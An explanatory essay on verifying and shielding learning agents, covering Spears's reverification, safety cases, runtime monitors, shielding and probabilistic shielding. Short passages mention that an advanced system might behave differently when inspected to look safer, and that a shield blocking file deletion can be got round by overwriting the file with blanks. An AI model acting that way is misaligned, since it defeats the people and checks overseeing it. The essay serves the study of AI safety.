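Spears wanted agents that adapt, behave predictably and respond in time. She recognised that these aims conflict, since learning makes an agent harder to predict and checking it takes time. In her chapter in *Agent Technology from a Formal Perspective*, usually dated 2006, she looked for ways to check whether a learning agent's behaviour stays within constraints people set beforehand. By this standard, an agent that learns badly is still safe if it breaks none of the constraints.

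Other researchers meant different things by "safe". The papers in *Safe Learning Agents*, from a 2002 spring symposium of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence, cover topics as varied as a driver's assistant for cars, learning in monkeys and the "social pathologies" of adaptive agents. Under one definition offered there, an agent is safe if people can trust their understanding of it and predict how learning will change it. Most people expect learning to improve an agent, so they expect it to keep solving every problem it could solve before. A lander that stops transmitting because its transmitter is damaged would not meet this definition, although the change is safe according to Spears's theorems.

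*User-Agent Value Alignment*, by Shapiro and Shachter, treats safety as a problem of delegation, in which a user has to rely on an agent that has other aims and perceives the problem differently. *Lyapunov Design for Safe Reinforcement Learning Control* is closer to Spears's work. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error from rewards. In this paper, the agent learns when to switch between controllers that engineers have designed to be safe however it switches between them. Learning affects how well the agent performs but can't make it unsafe, so nobody has to recheck it. Much later work used this approach.

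Spears's work reached a new audience in April 2014, when the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the risks of advanced AI, interviewed her for a series that also included specialists in control systems. That August, MIRI (2014) listed her "incremental reverification" in *Groundwork for AGI Safety Engineering* among the methods that researchers should extend to complex, adaptive systems. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means a machine that could pursue its goals in a very wide range of situations. MIRI put most of its own effort into working out what people should require of such a machine, partly because few others were doing so, and did not plan to extend her methods itself.

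### Writing the right rules

A computer can check only the rules that someone gives it. In MIRI's example, a programmer might write a rule against deception as "don't communicate information you believe to be false", which permits lies of omission and statements that are literally true but misleading. People can leave such cases unstated when they teach a child, but a machine may not infer them as a child would.

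Spears's Mars example has a smaller gap of this kind, because the lander L can satisfy P2 without ever getting rover F's samples. A designer who noticed this could write a stricter rule:

P3 = □ (F-deliver → ◇ (I-deliver ∧ L-receive))

Now the intermediary rover, I, has to deliver while L is receiving. P3 is still a response property, so Spears's methods apply to it. But P3 isn't quite right either, because the intermediary might hand over a load it picked up earlier, or F might deliver when the intermediary isn't ready to receive.

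The best reply on Spears's behalf is that a written rule at least lets people find what it leaves out. P2 is one line of logic, and a reader can see what it fails to require. MIRI recommends more work on formal validation, methods for checking that the properties match what the programmers and users want. That should help with a lander, but it helps much less with deception, because it is hard to say what counts as deception.

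MIRI thinks that writing a complete set of safe and useful criteria by hand for a general-purpose agent is hopelessly difficult, and suggests that the machine should learn what people want. This brings back Spears's original problem, because if the agent's goals also change as it learns, someone has to know which changes are acceptable.

### A proof about a model

Her proofs also assume that the agents' plans describe what really happens. Suppose that at the start of the mission F delivers, I receives and L transmits. L should then go to its receiving state. But if a faulty message leads L to believe that I delivered, L stays in its transmitting state, while I moves to its delivering state. At the next step I has to deliver and L may transmit, which breaks P1. Both agents have followed their plans and the proof is correct, but it applies only to agents that always observe each other correctly.

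John Rushby, a computer scientist who works on verification, proposed a wider framework in *A Safety-Case Approach for Certifying Adaptive Systems* (2009). A safety case is an explicit argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. A proof can support one step of the argument, while tests, engineering records and studies of the environment support others. In later work, which MIRI also recommends, Rushby separates doubts about the reasoning from doubts about our knowledge of the system and its surroundings. Formal verification can settle much of the doubt about the reasoning, but doubts about our knowledge, including those raised by the faulty message, need human experience and judgment.

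Bragg and Habli (2018), in *What is Acceptably Safe for Reinforcement Learning?*, have since outlined an argument that could serve as the basis for a reinforcement learning safety case. The argument makes the assumptions explicit, but it doesn't specify what an agent should do if one of them fails during deployment.

Nathan Fulton and André Platzer offered an answer in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods* (2018). They first prove that certain control choices are safe in a mathematical model. While the agent learns, a monitor checks whether observations fit the model. As long as they do, the agent may explore only the choices proved safe. If they don't, the agent stops pursuing efficiency and tries to return to conditions the model covers, though no proof guarantees that it will succeed.

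A monitor of this kind could help the lander. L believes that I delivered while L was transmitting, which can never happen under the verified plan. L therefore has evidence that either a message or the model is wrong, and it could pause at the next step instead of transmitting. The monitor would not have detected a false report that fitted the plan.

MIRI describes formal proofs about AGI as especially strong but still probabilistic evidence, because the assumptions behind them remain uncertain. Spears's theorems seem best read the same way when someone applies them to a physical robot. Although the theorems are certain, experiments have to test how closely the robot matches its automaton.

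### Blocking unsafe actions while the agent learns

Spears checks a plan after learning has changed it. An alternative is to let the agent learn without restriction but block its unsafe actions. Engineers had long used a related arrangement, the simplex architecture, in which a simple, trusted controller takes over if a more complex one is about to leave the safe range. MIRI mentions the simplex architecture as a possible check on advanced systems.

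In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2018), Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues build such a check automatically from rules in temporal logic and a simplified model of the environment. At each step, their shield can either give the learner a list of safe actions or replace the learner's choice if it is unsafe.

The shield has to block actions that are safe at the moment but could lead to a violation later. Alshiekh and colleagues use a water tank as one of their examples. In a simple version, the tank holds 100 litres, an open valve can raise the level by up to 2 litres a second, and the valve must keep each new setting for three seconds. Opening the valve at 97 litres breaks no rule at that moment, but the level could rise by 6 litres before the valve can close again. The shield therefore has to block opening the valve when the level is above 94 litres.

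To find such limits, the computer starts with the set W₀ of all states that break no rule. It then removes every state from which the agent has no reliable way to stay in the set:

Wₖ₊₁ = {s in Wₖ : some action in s leads only to states in Wₖ}

It repeats this until no more states drop out, which must happen eventually in a finite model. From any state that remains, at least one action keeps the agent inside the set whatever the environment does, and the shield allows only such actions. If the starting state has dropped out, no shield can guarantee that the agent will follow the rule.

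A shield could have prevented the failure caused by one of the changes in Spears's example. Suppose again that L learns to stay in its transmitting state after it transmits. The group can then reach a point where I must deliver and L may transmit or pause. Spears's check would reject the new plan, whereas a shield would let L keep it and block only the transmission at that point. L would then pause, I would go back to receiving, and P1 would hold.

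P2 still fails, though, because L can alternate forever between transmitting while I receives and pausing while I delivers. F can deliver repeatedly in such a run, but L never receives. The shield has no single action to block, because at every moment L might still receive later. Basic shields like this one enforce rules that something must never happen. To guarantee a response, a controller also has to steer the agent toward it, for example by setting a deadline after which a missing response counts as a violation.

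Spears's result about deletion explains why the learner under a shield needs no further checks. No matter how the learner changes its preferences, it can only choose among sequences that already obey the rule. The shield is also built so that the agent always has an allowed action, which Spears had left to the learner to ensure.

Shielding limits learning in the same way as her theorems. An agent can discover better ways to use the actions the shield permits, but if it needs an action the shield blocks, someone has to revise the model or the rule and compute the shield again. The size of the model also remains a problem, because the computer still has to search all of it once before learning starts.

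Shielding is close to Spears's idea but developed separately, out of reactive synthesis, the automatic construction of controllers from logical rules. It does not use her learning operators. MIRI, by contrast, cites her directly in its agenda and asks others to extend her method.

### Allowing a small risk

A shield that allows no risk can be too cautious. On a slippery surface, where almost every movement could cause a fall, it may have to keep a robot still. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall, 2025) instead requires the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state to stay below a chosen limit.

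Comparing each action with that limit separately isn't enough, because an agent with a limit of 1 percent could take a 1 percent risk, survive, and take another, until an accident became likely. The agent therefore has to track how much risk it may still take. The method adds this amount to the agent's state, and a shield then removes the choices that would exceed it.

The arithmetic for one step is simple. Suppose the limit is 1 percent and the agent takes an action with a 0.4 percent chance of immediate failure. If it survives, its remaining allowance r must satisfy

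0.004 + 0.996r ≤ 0.01

so r can be at most about 0.6 percent. An action with a 1 percent chance of failure would have used up everything, and from then on the agent could take only actions that let it avoid failure with certainty. When an action can lead to several different states, the agent can divide the allowance among them, but each state has to get at least as much as the lowest risk that the agent can achieve from there.

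Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that the agent stays within the limit both during and after training. Their method scales better than earlier methods with strict guarantees, which often relied on linear programming and so needed a lot of computation for large models. But it requires knowing the probabilities that matter for safety, which Spears's approach does not. If the chance of failure is 0.4 percent in the model but 2 percent in reality, the agent will take too much risk even though it calculates correctly from the model.

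### Agents that are not small automata

Spears's agents follow small automata, but many modern agents run on neural networks, which compute their outputs from large numbers of adjustable weights. Even a small greyscale image of 84 by 84 pixels, with 256 shades for each pixel, has more than 10¹⁶⁰⁰⁰ possible values, so no search can check them one by one. A single training step can also change every weight, and so change the agent's response to situations unrelated to the one it learned from. Nobody can tell just by looking at such a step whether it amounts to deleting or widening a transition.

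Researchers knew that AI was hard to check well before neural networks reached their present size. In their 2005 survey, *Verification and Validation and Artificial Intelligence*, Menzies and Pecheur acknowledge that adaptive, nondeterministic and complex systems are hard to check by conventional methods, but argue that enough other methods are readily available. In 2014, MIRI was less hopeful, especially about systems that act on their own in unfamiliar surroundings.

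Researchers can verify some networks directly. In *Reluplex* (2017), Katz, Barrett and colleagues proved properties of networks for an experimental system that helps aircraft avoid collisions. Each network had 300 hidden units, and some of the proofs took hours. Later tools handle much larger networks, but they often prove only narrow properties, for example that small changes to one particular image do not change how the network classifies it. These results are far more limited than a proof about everything a general-purpose agent might do.

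The stronger reply is to verify the shield around the network instead of the network itself. A shield needs a model of the actions and their consequences, but it does not depend on how the learner chooses, so the network can be any size. This works well if the dangerous actions are few and easy to recognise, as with a valve or a vehicle's brakes, but less well for an agent with general access to a computer. For instance, if a shield blocked every command that deletes a user's file, the agent could still overwrite the file with blanks. The rule is again difficult to specify because it has to cover every route to the harm.

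*Position Paper* (2025), on what to expect from AGI agents, objects more generally that an agent needs autonomy, its own motivation and lifelong learning to be generally intelligent, and that these will inevitably make it capable of dangerous behaviour. It considers a universally trustworthy AGI no more realistic than a universally trustworthy human. Spears's results give this some support, since she found no guarantee for learning that adds new options. But an agent capable of a harmful action may still be unable to carry it out in a given setting. A bank, for example, can restrict what an employee may do with its money without first proving that the employee is honest.

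Large networks weaken Spears's approach in a way that a shield cannot fully repair. MIRI warns that an advanced system might act so as to look safer than it is when people inspect it. An agent whose plan is a small automaton can't pass her check this way, because the check examines the plan itself and covers every run. With a network that nobody can read, inspectors depend more on watching its behaviour, which the system may be able to change when it is inspected.

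### Using AI to verify software

AI systems have meanwhile become useful for producing proofs. A language model can write a proof that an ordinary program has some security property, such as never reading memory outside its own data, and a separate program can check the proof step by step.

This is a different task from Spears's. The libraries do not learn, so a proof about one of them stays valid until someone edits the code. A separate program can check each proof, so no one has to trust Claude. The proofs give no assurance about how Claude will behave after further training. Proofs like these could still help with her problem indirectly. If they become easy enough to write, engineers could produce a new one after each change to an adaptive controller, provided they can describe the controller and its rules precisely.

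The mathematician and computer scientist David Dalrymple pursued a more ambitious use of proofs in the Safeguarded AI programme of ARIA, a British research funding agency. *Alignment with Awakening*, a July 2026 episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, gives his reasons for moving away from that agenda. He no longer thinks global coordination around safe uses of AI is plausible, and now puts more weight on whether AI systems can recognise shared notions of good and cooperate to defend them. He still considers verified software and the tools for producing proofs essential.
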